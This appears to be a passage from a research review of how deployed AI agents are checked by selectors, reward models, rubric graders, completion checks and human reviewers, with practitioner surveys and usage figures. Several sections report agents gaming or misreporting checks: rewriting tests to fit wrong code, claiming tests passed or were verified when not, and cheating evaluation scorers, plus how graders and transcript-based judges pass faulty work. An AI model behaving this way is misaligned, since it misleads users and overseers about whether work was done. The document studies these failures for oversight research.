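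Cursor asked the newer swarm to rebuild the database program SQLite from its manual. Every configuration eventually passed every test in a large suite that the agents did not know existed. Because the agents could not tune their code to that suite, the result is better evidence of quality than passing tests they could use while working. It doesn't show how much the reviewers helped, since Cursor had also changed how the agents divided their work and built a new version control system for them.

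### What automated selection adds

Coding products could use a selector like the one in *CodeMonkeys*, a system from Stanford and Oxford that Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested on SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten candidate edits and a test script for each, then revised each edit and its script in up to eight rounds. The system ran all the scripts on all the edits and kept the three edits that passed most often. Finally, the model wrote new tests to tell those three apart and chose one.

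The whole run cost $2,291.90, or about $4.60 per issue. Most of the money went on writing the candidates, and 5.8% went on selecting among them.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, relied on a trained reward model that its developers called a critic. In Wang (2025), *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the training data came from agent runs that ended with unit tests. A run scored $r_T=1$ if its final code passed every test and 0 otherwise, and each earlier action received a discounted share:

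$$r_t=\gamma\,r_{t+1}=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,r_T,\qquad \gamma=0.99$$

An action 50 steps before the end of a successful run therefore scores about 0.61, and every action in a failed run scores 0. Once trained, the critic predicts these values without running any tests. OpenHands used it to choose among five complete attempts, which raised the share of issues solved from 60.6% to 66.4%. Of the selectors described here, this critic is the closest to a training reward at run time, because it learned to predict the kind of test outcome that developers use in reinforcement learning. At the time, Wang said that integrating it into the product was still in progress.

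By February 2026, the methods had become more elaborate. When the choice of the next tool is uncertain, the system built by Mao and colleagues at Ant Group samples four possible actions, scores them with a small judge model and extends the better branches. The judge's scores therefore affect the work before a patch exists. A second agent later merges the tests from all the branches into one suite. The system discards patches that do badly on that suite, and three models vote on the rest.

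| System | Candidates | One attempt | After selection | If selection were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| OpenHands with critic | 5 | 60.6% | 66.4% | – |
| EGSS with Kimi-K2 | 8 | 63.2% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| EGSS with GLM-4.6 | 8 | 65.8% | 74.6% | 79.6% |

For CodeMonkeys, "one attempt" is a random pick from the ten candidates. Its selector closed about half of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. The two EGSS runs closed around 60% of the equivalent gap, but part of their gain came from better candidates. With Kimi-K2, eight ordinary attempts and a conventional selector reached only 66.4%.

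A stronger model can make it unnecessary to generate and compare several candidates. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the same issues with one attempt in a simple harness, nearly as many as GLM-4.6 solved with eight candidates, a judge and a vote. One user in Cursor's launch thread wrote that they never ran several agents because they always chose the best model.

### Benchmark scores that customers may not get

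Anthropic has published scores with and without candidate selection. In its May 2025 announcement of the Claude 4 models, it reported that Opus 4 scored 72.5% and Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per problem. The scores rose to 79.4% and 80.2% when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the project's visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose the best of the rest. According to a footnote, this process used no information from the benchmark's hidden tests.

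The footnote is clear evidence that a leading developer had a working reward model for patches and had measured its benefit at roughly seven points, but it is weak evidence that the model ran for customers. A customer who requested a patch from Claude received one sample, and the announcement offered no setting for adding the parallel attempts or the scoring model. Customers could build a similar selector, but they would need their own scoring model.

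### Reviewers that vote

Automated code review adds another evaluator after the agent finishes. By mid-2026, OpenAI had Codex review every pull request at the company, and customers could turn on the same automatic reviews. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

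Some code review tools use voting internally. In early 2026, Cursor's engineers said that the first version of Bugbot, the company's review product, read each code change eight times, with the parts of the change in random order. It dropped any problem found in only one reading and sent the rest to a validator model to catch false alarms.

A calculation shows why repetition helps. Suppose each reading finds a real bug 30% of the time and raises a particular false alarm 5% of the time, and the readings are independent. The chance that at least two of the eight readings report the problem is

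$$1-(1-p)^8-8p(1-p)^7$$

which comes to about 75% for the bug and 6% for the false alarm. Real readings by one model are not independent, so a bug that the model fails to understand will escape all eight.

This vote selects among comments and does not change the code. It becomes part of a loop if an agent receives the comments and revises the patch, and a gate if the patch cannot be merged until the reviewer approves it. In the GitHub logs, 1.6% of sessions began with a request to address review feedback, but that feedback may have come from people as well as machines.

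Models also often misjudge whether finished code is correct. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models for this verdict without revealing who had written the code, the models were right 53% of the time. The review bots now in wide use have an easier job, because they can help by finding some bugs even if they cannot certify that code has none.

### Code that passes and is still wrong

Test suites can accept wrong code, and Stroebl and colleagues showed that this limits what any number of retries can achieve. The problem is worse when agents write the tests themselves, because one misunderstanding can produce both the faulty code and a test that accepts it. Mao and colleagues found that 157 of the 440 runs in which Kimi-K2 checked its own work (36%) ended with a wrong patch, compared with 13 of the 56 runs without such checks (23%). Self-checking probably didn't cause the difference, since agents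 may skip it on easy issues.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents on long programming tasks, includes a case that shows how a bad test can do harm. An agent running Qwen 3.8 Max was building a mail system and had the relevant internet standard in its workspace. It wrote a test that contradicted the standard, then reversed the order of a command's arguments to make the code match the test. Agents in the study typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. Successful runs of the same steps more often checked the code against something independent of the agent's expectations.

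Tests may also leave most of the code unexamined. *SCATE* (2026) describes a session in which Gemini CLI had to write tests for a class in a Java library and reported that they were "generated and verified" when they exercised just 31% of the branches in the code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by agents in Java and Python and found that error handling was especially poorly covered. An agent that stops when such tests pass leaves the code they don't run unchecked.

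Undetected mistakes then affect later work. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents extend one software feature in several stages without telling them whether earlier stages had passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents met the new requirements in 70.2% of stages after a success but only 22.6% after a failure. Harder features could explain some of that gap. Cuadron and Gupta controlled for difficulty by also posing the same request on the developers' own code, and failure was still 9 to 19 points more common when agents built on broken work.

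A patch that behaves correctly may still be unacceptable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2025 that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from two open-source projects. None of the passing patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge, because of problems such as missing tests, poor documentation and low code quality. A project's tests measure behaviour, so an agent that loops until they pass can stop without fixing these other problems.

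### Agents that game the check

Some wrong patches pass because the agent tried to get past the check instead of fixing the code, for example by deleting an assertion or marking a test to be skipped.

On ordinary tasks, recent coding-agent products seldom take a shortcut and report the job as done. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) set up small repositories that each offered a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 runs, most of the 14 configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also searched the agents' changes for new markers that would skip a test and found none.

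False accounts of testing may be somewhat more common. *Low-Cost Assays* also compared each final message with the agent's command log and counted three faults together: claiming that tests pass when none had run, not mentioning a destructive command, and giving almost no explanation of edits. Gemini CLI committed one of these faults in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most configurations committed none. The count does not show how many of those runs involved a false claim about tests.

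The results are very different on harder tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider the figures robust, but the 24-fold difference leaves little doubt that the model often got past the scorer without doing the task.

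These were evaluation tasks, some of them very long, so the result does not measure how often agents cheat on customers' code. It still matters for selector design, because a harness that keeps whichever of eight patches passes the most tests scores a patch that passes by cheating as highly as a correct one.

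## Product documentation for graders and completion checks in agents

An agent writing a research brief can't check its drafts by running tests, as a coding agent can. In 2026, several companies built judges into their agent platforms to evaluate this kind of work. Developers have to configure these judges, so the companies document them in much more detail than their premium chat modes.

### A grader with a rubric

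Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs Claude-based agents for outside developers. Its Outcomes feature, which is in public beta, adds a grader. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer sends a task description and a rubric that lists what the finished work must satisfy. Anthropic recommends concrete criteria, such as "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values".

When the agent finishes a draft, the harness starts the grader in a separate context window, so the grader has no access to the agent's reasoning. The grader marks each criterion and explains which ones failed. The harness passes that explanation to the agent, which revises its work. The loop runs for three rounds by default and 20 at most. It stops early if the work passes, if the user interrupts, or if the rubric does not fit the task.

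Outcomes runs only when a developer defines an outcome, but the developer's customers may then have a judge check their outputs without requesting it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes how the writing tool Spiral scores each draft against its publisher's editorial principles and the user's style, and returns only the drafts that pass.

Anthropic claims that Outcomes improved task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in its own tests. It also reports gains of 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files, but doesn't give baseline success rates or the number of tasks. In the earlier *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic credited a gain of up to 10 points to Managed Agents as a whole, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the grader.

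### One brief through the loop

*Outcomes*, an Anthropic tutorial by Nowicki and Bhat (2026), follows one task from start to finish. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The rubric listed seven topics and set a specific standard for each. For every source, the grader also had to check that the page loaded, that the quotation appeared there word for word, and that it supported the claim. The grader used the same model and tools as the agent, so it could open the cited pages.

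| Draft | Topics passed | What the grader objected to | What the writer did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 of 7 | No figure for demand charges (fees for peak power use); a charging company's loss cited to a news site | Added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and looked for the company's filings |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | The filing cited was a press release, not an annual or quarterly report | Found the annual report |
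| 3 | 7 of 7 | Nothing | – |

The process took just under 13 minutes. The grader's second objection is impressive because the press release was on the regulator's own website and could easily have been mistaken for the right document.

Even so, the final brief appears to break the rubric in two places. The rubric required the company's most recent annual or quarterly report. The brief cites the report for 2024, but the run took place in spring 2026, and a listed American company would normally have filed several newer ones by then. The quotation meant to support the $126.7 million loss is only a table heading with no loss figure. The grader passed both items, and Nowicki and Bhat mention neither problem.

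They do warn that the "default failure mode is a grader that approves everything". If a rubric asks only whether the brief covers demand charges, the grader can find a paragraph that mentions them and pass the brief without opening a source. They also advise developers to anticipate the writer's shortcuts. For example, unless the rubric forbids it, the writer may replace a dead link with a link to a copy on another site, and the grader will accept it. A rubric therefore has to withstand some optimisation by the writer, even in an ordinary office task.

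### How much pressure a few rounds apply

The model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout an Outcomes session. What changes is the text the policy receives. If $y_k$ is draft $k$ and $g_k$ is the grader's feedback on it, the next draft comes from

$$y_{k+1}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\,y_1,g_1,\dots,y_k,g_k)$$

The loop thus optimises the work against the rubric within one session, although the training reward plays no part.

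A simple model gives a sense of the pressure. Suppose a draft meets each of $m$ criteria independently with probability $p$. Without feedback, the agent writes $k$ fresh drafts and needs one that meets every criterion. With feedback, it keeps what passed and retries only what failed. The chances of success are

$$\text{no feedback: }1-(1-p^m)^k\qquad\qquad\text{feedback: }\bigl(1-(1-p)^k\bigr)^m$$

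If a draft must meet seven criteria and has an independent chance of $p=0.7$ of meeting each, it passes 8% of the time. Three fresh drafts raise this to 23%, and three drafts with feedback raise it to 83%. An agent without feedback would need about 20 drafts to do as well. In practice, fixing one fault can cause another, but counting rounds alone clearly understates the pressure from the grader.

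The loop stops as soon as a draft passes, which limits the optimization pressure. Extra rounds make a pass more likely but do not push the work towards ever higher scores, as a larger $n$ does in best-of-n. If the drafts that pass resemble first drafts that happened to meet all seven criteria, the output has moved about 2.5 nats from the policy's distribution, which is between best-of-16 and best-of-64. However, the writer also receives the grader's explanations, so it may produce work that it would hardly ever have produced as a first draft.

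### Claude Code's completion check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a cheaper judge that runs only when a user types /goal followed by a condition. Whenever the agent tries to stop, the harness first sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model. Anthropic lists three possible verdicts:

- Met: the harness clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- Not yet met: the agent starts another turn, with the small model's reason as guidance.
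- Impossible: the harness clears the goal and records a failure.

The small model cannot run commands or open files, so it can judge only what appears in the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that the agent's output can show have been met, such as a test command finishing without an error.

In the calendar example, a user might set the goal "the calendar tests pass and no test file changes". An agent that hardcodes the date the test expects would meet that condition, so the evaluator would have no grounds to reject its work. A developer who runs five to ten agents a day likewise says in *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) that the evaluator checks whether the transcript meets the user's rules and does not judge the quality of the work.

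Unlike Outcomes, /goal has no fixed limit on the number of rounds. A user who wants one has to write it into the condition, for example "or stop after 20 turns", and the small model judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached that limit. The harness also returns control if the agent goes several turns without using a tool.

The command is a shortcut for a Stop hook, a check that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to finish. Users can also put a Stop hook in a settings file, where it applies to every session in its scope. The hook can run a script instead of a model, so a team can keep sessions from ending until the test suite passes rather than rely on the agent to run the tests.

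Some products also have a second model approve risky actions.

### Equivalents at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's Codex also has a /goal command, but the model doing the work decides when the goal is complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a harness that starts another turn whenever the conversation is idle, the goal is still active and some of the budget remains. The harness prompts the model to compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test results, before marking it complete. OpenAI describes no separate grader. Codex stops when it is "confident it has reached the stopping condition", according to OpenAI's *Follow a goal*.

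OpenAI made the command generally available on 21 May 2026, the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported. It is on by default in the command-line version from release 0.133, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.133* (2026). Users can therefore type the command, but no goal runs until they do.

Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents, includes a template for loops. *Loop template workflow agent* gives an example in which one model criticises a short story and another revises it. The critic checks that the story has at least four sentences, a beginning, middle and end, and one descriptive detail. The loop ends after five rounds, or earlier if the critic replies "No major issues found." and the reviser then calls a tool to stop it. Developers choose whether to use the template and must write the stopping rule themselves. In version 2.0 of the Python and Go kits,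 Google replaced such templates with more flexible workflows that can also contain loops.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent, which writes long reports, can have one company's model review another's work. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a mode called Critique, in which GPT drafts the report and Claude checks and improves it before delivery. According to Microsoft, Claude's pass is meant to improve the report's structure and completeness and to ensure that citations support key statements. Because Claude also revises the draft, it acts more like a second author than a grader that only returns marks. Microsoft says a companion mode runs both models on the same question and adds a summary to their two reports, which leaves the choice to the user.

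The evidence that Critique helps is weak. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* quotes Microsoft as saying that Researcher now scores 13.8% higher on DRACO, a benchmark for research reports. But according to TestingCatalog, the comparison is with Perplexity's system running Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft would have to compare Researcher with and without Critique to isolate its effect.

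It is also unclear whether Critique is on by default. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported at launch that Critique would run whenever users left the model choice on "Auto". Microsoft's help page says the default model uses it automatically if Anthropic's models are enabled. But Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)*, says it runs when "Critique" is selected. Users also had to belong to the Frontier early-access programme, and Microsoft (2026) still listed the feature as in development in August.

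| Feature | What decides that the work is done | Limit on rounds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A separate grader with tools | 3 by default, 20 at most | Public beta; a developer must define the outcome |
| /goal in Claude Code | A small model reading the transcript | None unless the user sets one | Optional |
| /goal in Codex | The model doing the work | A budget | Generally available; optional |
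| Google's loop template | Whatever the developer builds | 5 in the example | Optional; replaced in version 2.0 for Python and Go |
| Critique | Claude, after one pass over GPT's draft | One review | Early access; accounts of the default conflict |

### How often graders are right

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the kind of task that Outcomes gives its grader. In 2,458 cases, human annotators decided whether an agent's output met a particular criterion, and 18 models then made the same judgements. The models were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails, so guessing scores 50%.

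The best judge scored 94.7% on research reports and 89.4% on coding sessions, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. Coding was harder, probably because the session records averaged 49,400 tokens, seven times the length of the reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in Anthropic's charging example, scored 89.4% on reports and 83.0% on coding. These judges worked only from the text they received, so a grader that can open files and web pages may do better.

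A common mistake was to accept partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion. One agent was told never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a key but cited the rule as its reason, and the judge passed it because it had kept the key secret. The table heading accepted as evidence of a loss in the charging brief looks like the same kind of mistake. Judges also made the opposite mistake of adding requirements that were not in the criterion. In a loop, an overly strict verdict usually adds another round, while an overly lenient one can let faulty work reach the user.

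More rounds also give a grader more chances to pass faulty work by mistake. Suppose the agent cannot fix one criterion and the grader wrongly passes it 5.3% of the time, independently in each round. The faulty work then has a 15% chance of passing within three rounds and a 66% chance within 20. Outcomes starts a fresh grader each round, which prevents the agent from gradually persuading it but makes a mistaken pass more likely. Real grading errors are partly consistent from round to round, so the true increase is probably smaller.

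A judge's accuracy also depends on how the platform runs it. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding session into one call, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than 10 points. Voting among three to five verdicts from the same judge helped, mostly by removing random errors. On average, only 16% of the leading judges' errors on research reports and 21% on coding sessions overlapped, so a judge from another developer may catch faults that the first one misses. This gives some support to Microsoft's use of models from two companies.

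### Judging from an incomplete record

A judge that reads a transcript depends on what the transcript contains. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) showed seven models the same agent runs in full and with some of the evidence hidden. One version replaced several detailed steps with a single summary action, another showed what a helper agent returned but not how it had done the work, and a third replaced part of the earlier history with a marker.

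Of the verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31% were wrong or missing after each of the first two changes, and 20% after the third. Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Asking the judge again without them recovered only a quarter to a third in the settings tested, so the missing evidence explains most of the failures.

Some of these figures reflect judges declining to give a verdict, which many did on a shortened record when the researchers told them to identify their evidence first. Judges that answered directly lost fewer correct verdicts, about 16% after the first change, but nearly all of those became wrong answers. For a completion check, declining to answer is safer than answering wrongly, provided the harness does not treat a missing verdict as a pass.

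The result matters for Claude Code's /goal, which also relies on the agent's conversation. Claude Code waits for helper agents to finish before running the check, but their detailed work may still be missing from the main conversation. The small model would then have to rely on a summary. The researchers tested several small models, but not the one Claude Code uses.

A judge that can gather its own evidence avoids part of this problem, but tools do not guarantee better verdicts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai et al., 2026) compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains. The benchmarks mainly tested preferences between answers, so they may have missed the cases where opening a file or web page helps most.

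### Grading one's own work

Nowicki and Bhat argue that a separate grader is needed even when the writing agent has the rubric, because the agent is still grading its own work. It will report a pass whenever it judges that it has met the criteria, and it won't return to a source to check a quotation it got wrong. Osmani likewise has one agent write a change and another verify it. In his example, an agent accepts a page's speed because it tested only on a desktop computer, when the user cares about phones.

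These are reasonable arguments, but neither source measures the effect of a separate grader. A fair test would compare a writer that grades itself with a writer that has a separate grader, giving both the same rubric, tools and number of rounds. Anthropic's comparison is with a standard prompting loop, so the gain could also come from the rubric or the extra revisions.

A fresh context also only partly separates the grader from the writer when both run the same model. The grader doesn't see the writer's reasoning, but it shares the writer's blind spots. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, models did not judge finished code reliably even when its author was hidden.

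### Availability and use

The Anthropic and OpenAI documentation shows that these judges exist and explains how they work, but it does not report how many sessions use them. The default of three rounds applies only after a developer has defined an outcome, and few users may type a command even if it is generally available. Usage could also vary widely between customers, since one popular product built on Outcomes might account for more grading than thousands of individual developers.

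## Surveys of practitioners and usage data

Surveys give a better estimate than product documentation of how many systems use evaluators, because researchers can ask the teams that run them. The most detailed is *Measuring Agents in Production* by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), who work at three American universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users and collected 306 valid responses to an online survey. The main survey results cover only the 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot.

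### What the teams said

Pan and colleagues asked respondents which methods "currently integrated" into the system made them confident that its output was consistently good. Respondents could choose more than one method. The methods fall into four groups, and the number of systems in each group can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Methods offered | Share | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
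| People | Expert review, checking citations by hand, crowdsourced ratings, probing for weaknesses | 74% | 23 |
| Models | Judges, critique models, comparison between models, majority voting, confidence estimates, automated probing | 52% | 16 |
| Rules | Grammar and syntax checks, rules specific to a field | 42% | 13 |
| Cross-references | Fact-checking against trusted sources, automatic citation checks | 39% | 12 |

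Human review is the most common check, and 12 of the 16 teams that use models for checking also use people. A person who approves an agent's work before it takes effect acts as a gate. For example, one team's agent diagnoses faults in a company's servers and suggests repairs, and an engineer decides which to carry out. The engineer's judgement, like a user's choice between drafts, gives a program no score to exploit, so human review adds little to the case that deployed systems need robust reward functions.

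### How much weight the 52% can bear

Respondents answered this question for only 31 of the 86 deployed systems. All questions were optional, and this one was in an extra part that respondents could decline after finishing the core survey. The 31 are not a random sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through a Berkeley summit, a meetup, an online course and their professional networks, and people who care about evaluation may have been more willing to continue. Even with random sampling, the 95% interval around 52% would run from roughly 34% to 70%. With no assumptions about the 55 systems without an answer, the share among all 86 could be anywhere from 19% to 83%.

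The wording matters as much as the sample size. Pan and colleagues often call the 52% "LLM-as-a-judge", but a team could be counted in that group without using a judge. Majority voting was enough to qualify, and so was having a model attack the system with hostile prompts, which a team might do only before release. The description of "self-consistency checks" also included step-by-step reasoning used to keep an answer logical, which can happen within a single pass.

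The question also did not separate checks on live output from checks during development. Pan and colleagues say the answers cover both, although the wording "currently integrated" suggests live output. The share of systems in which a judge can change what a user receives could therefore be well below half.

Pan and colleagues also asked about inference-time scaling, which comes closer to measuring selection. They defined it as making several calls, to one or more models, instead of one call to answer a single question or choose a single step. Among deployed systems, 31% used it, compared with 44% of experimental ones. Best-of-n would count, but so would combining the outputs of different models without scoring them. So among the teams that answered, at most about 31% of deployed systems chose among candidates by score, assuming the teams understood the question and knew what their model supplier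 was running.

### A judge that calls in an expert

The interviews show more clearly when judges were used. In seven of the 20 cases, a judge evaluated output while the agent was serving users. The judge gave every final response a confidence score. If the score was above a preset threshold, the system accepted the response automatically; otherwise it sent the response to a human expert. Experts also checked a fixed share of all runs, such as 5%, even when the judge was confident.

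Suppose such an agent handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 90% of them right, and the judge passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. These figures are invented, but they show why the design appeals to a team with too few experts:

- The judge passes 8,550 right answers and 300 wrong ones, so the error rate among accepted answers falls from 10% to 3.4%.
- Experts receive the 1,150 answers that the judge rejected.
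- If they also check 5% of the accepted answers, that adds about 440, of which about 15 are wrong.

The experts review about 1,600 answers instead of 10,000. They find fifteen errors a day, which is enough to show that the judge is too lenient, but the other 285 wrong answers go undetected.

This judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the agent does not retry after a rejection. At a pass rate of 88.5%, the distribution of accepted answers differs from the policy's own by 0.12 nats, compared with up to 0.64 nats for best-of-4. Developers use what they learn from the checks to revise the agent's instructions between requests.

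A few of the interviewed teams relied more on automated checks. One split its agents into generators and verifiers so that they could work with less supervision. Another had an agent work in a copy of the production environment to move code to a new system, and merged the changes only after software had verified them. By contrast, one company used no automated evaluation and adjusted its agent for each client based on experts' comments.

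### Why people do so much of the checking

Most of these agents took at most ten steps before needing human input. Of the 60 deployed systems with an answer, 47% took four or fewer and another 22% took five to ten. Over 90% served people directly, more often a company's employees than its customers, so there was usually someone who could judge the result.

About two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and many of these agents replace work that takes a person far longer, such as preparing a request for insurance approval. Minutes are enough to generate four answers in parallel and rank them, so lack of time does not explain why so few teams generate several candidates.

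A more likely obstacle is the lack of a score that teams trust. An AI insurance agent's mistakes may be discovered only when a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test questions with known answers. One team that built a set spent months on the first 40 or so scenarios and another six months reaching about 100. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the point where selection starts to do harm requires measurements of true quality, which most of these teams would have had to collect first.

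Few of the teams had a reward model to reuse. Fourteen of the 20 relied entirely on off-the-shelf models, and only one used a model further trained with reinforcement learning for its task. Seventeen used closed models, whose developers sell access to the policy but not to the reward model. The narrowest version of the no-reward premise, that nothing computes the training reward in deployment, probably holds for nearly all of these systems, even those with a judge.

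When Pan and colleagues included prototypes as well as deployed systems, runs were longer and automated checks were relatively more common. They think production teams deliberately give agents less autonomy. The prototypes of 2025 may instead have been early versions of more automated products, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

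### Other surveys of 2025

LangChain, which sells tools for building and evaluating agents, ran a larger survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, in late 2025. It received 1,340 responses, 63% of them from the technology industry and about half from companies with fewer than 100 people. Of the organisations that evaluated their agents, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used a judge. Since 29.5% of all respondents did no evaluation, those using a judge made up about 38% of everyone surveyed.

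Unlike Pan and colleagues, LangChain asked about offline and online evaluation separately. Offline evaluation, on prepared test sets, was more common than online evaluation, at 52.4% against 37.3%. Among respondents with agents in production, 44.8% evaluated online. LangChain describes online evaluation as observing production data to detect problems, which could include scoring replies after users have received them, so the 44.8% may include respondents who don't use evaluators at inference. LangChain also did not report how many of the judges ran online.

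Offline evaluation seems to be growing faster than online evaluation. In an earlier survey, LangChain's *State of AI Agents*, 39.8% of respondents mentioned offline evaluation and 32.5% mentioned online evaluation. The surveys had different respondents and may have asked different questions, so only the larger change, a rise of nearly 13 points for offline evaluation, is big enough to be informative.

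Judges were rarer in a smaller academic study from the first half of 2025. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly through a supplier's API. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 consulted experts and 12 began with informal "vibe checks", but only three used a judge. One of the three used it to check whether a chatbot's answers were grounded in the documents it had retrieved. One participant considered judges but rejected them as a "black box".

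The title refers to the gap between having evaluation results and knowing what to change. Teams could see that an answer was bad but couldn't tell whether the prompt, the retrieval step or the model had caused the problem. One participant, who worked on an educational platform, found a model's evaluation more useful when it identified specific weak passages than when it gave a number. Coding agents likewise repaired more of their mistakes when told which test had failed.

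van der Maden and colleagues also summarise a study of teams at Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Manual testing took up 76.6% of the teams' effort, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Even at a company with ample computing resources, people did most of the work.

| Source | Run by | Sample | Use people | Use models or judges | Live checks counted separately |
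|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, survey | Universities, IBM, a bank | 31 deployed systems | 74% | 52%, including voting and critique models | No |
| Pan and colleagues, interviews | Same | 20 deployed systems | All that use judges | 7 with a judge on live output | Yes |
| LangChain | A vendor of evaluation tools | 1,340 responses; shares are of those that evaluate | 60% | 53% | Yes, but not for judges |
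| van der Maden and colleagues | Universities | 19 practitioners | 17 through user feedback, 15 through experts | 3 | No |

### What providers can count

Model providers can measure usage directly instead of surveying practitioners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified each call from its context. About 73% appeared to come from agents with a person involved in some way, and 80% from agents with at least one safeguard. The 80% figure is not the share with an evaluator, because a safeguard could be a limit on which files the agent may open, which doesn't evaluate its output.

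The 73% is a share of tool calls and Pan and colleagues' 74% is a share of systems, so their closeness is probably a coincidence. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where a person would have had many more steps to approve.

In Anthropic's data on whole Claude Code sessions, the median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. At the peak in early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. By default, the user must approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had moved from approving every action to monitoring the agent and intervening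 when something went wrong. In sessions without approvals, any check on each action has to be automatic.

None of these figures shows how often a system generates several candidates or runs a grader. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate API requests into sessions. If a customer's harness requests eight patches and then asks the model to choose one, the provider receives nine requests with nothing to mark them as one selection. A sample of tool calls would also miss any grading request that uses no tools.

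Usage data from routing services has a similar limitation. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens using data from OpenRouter, found that reasoning models' share of tokens had risen steadily since early 2025. It also describes a shift from single replies towards multi-step work with tools. But long reasoning can still be a single pass, and a tool call may only look up the weather. These trends create more opportunities to use evaluators, but they do not show how often evaluators are used.

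### Comparison with the product documentation

In both the survey results and the documentation, people usually make the final decision. Codex and Cursor let the user choose among best-of-n outputs, and the judges described in Pan and colleagues' interviews send doubtful cases to experts. In both kinds of evidence, judges on live output mostly act as gates or in loops, and few systems silently pick the highest-scoring draft.

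When work fails a check, Anthropic's Outcomes feature returns it to the agent, whereas the interviewed teams sent it to a person. This difference may be due to timing, since the surveys all ended by early December 2025, before the companies built graders into their agent platforms. A survey taken now could find many more systems that return failed work to the agent.

The figures for automated tests also seem to conflict, in large part because of what was counted. In some experiments, coding agents ran tests in nearly every run, but only 42% of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues used rules, a category that includes compiling code and running its tests. The survey covered 26 fields, with finance and corporate services among the largest, and gave every system equal weight regardless of how many users it had. In Anthropic's data, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool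 calls.

Suppose coding agents are 20% of systems but make half of all tool calls, and that 90% of them run automated tests, compared with 30% of other agents. Then 42% of systems run them, but those systems make 60% of the tool calls. These figures are hypothetical, but coding's share of agent use is probably still growing. In a later study, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

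## Case reports from discovery systems that evolve or rank candidates

In the surveys of 2025, few teams generated several candidates for one request, probably because they had no score they trusted. For some problems, a short program can provide such a score by measuring, for example, how much computing power a schedule wastes or how tightly circles fit into a box. Several companies and universities have built systems that use these scores to guide hundreds or thousands of calls to a language model. The score is usually not the reward that trained the model, so the narrowest version of the no-reward premise may still hold. The other two versions do not hold, because an evaluator acts on every candidate and exerts far more selection pressure than a choice among a few drafts.

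### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

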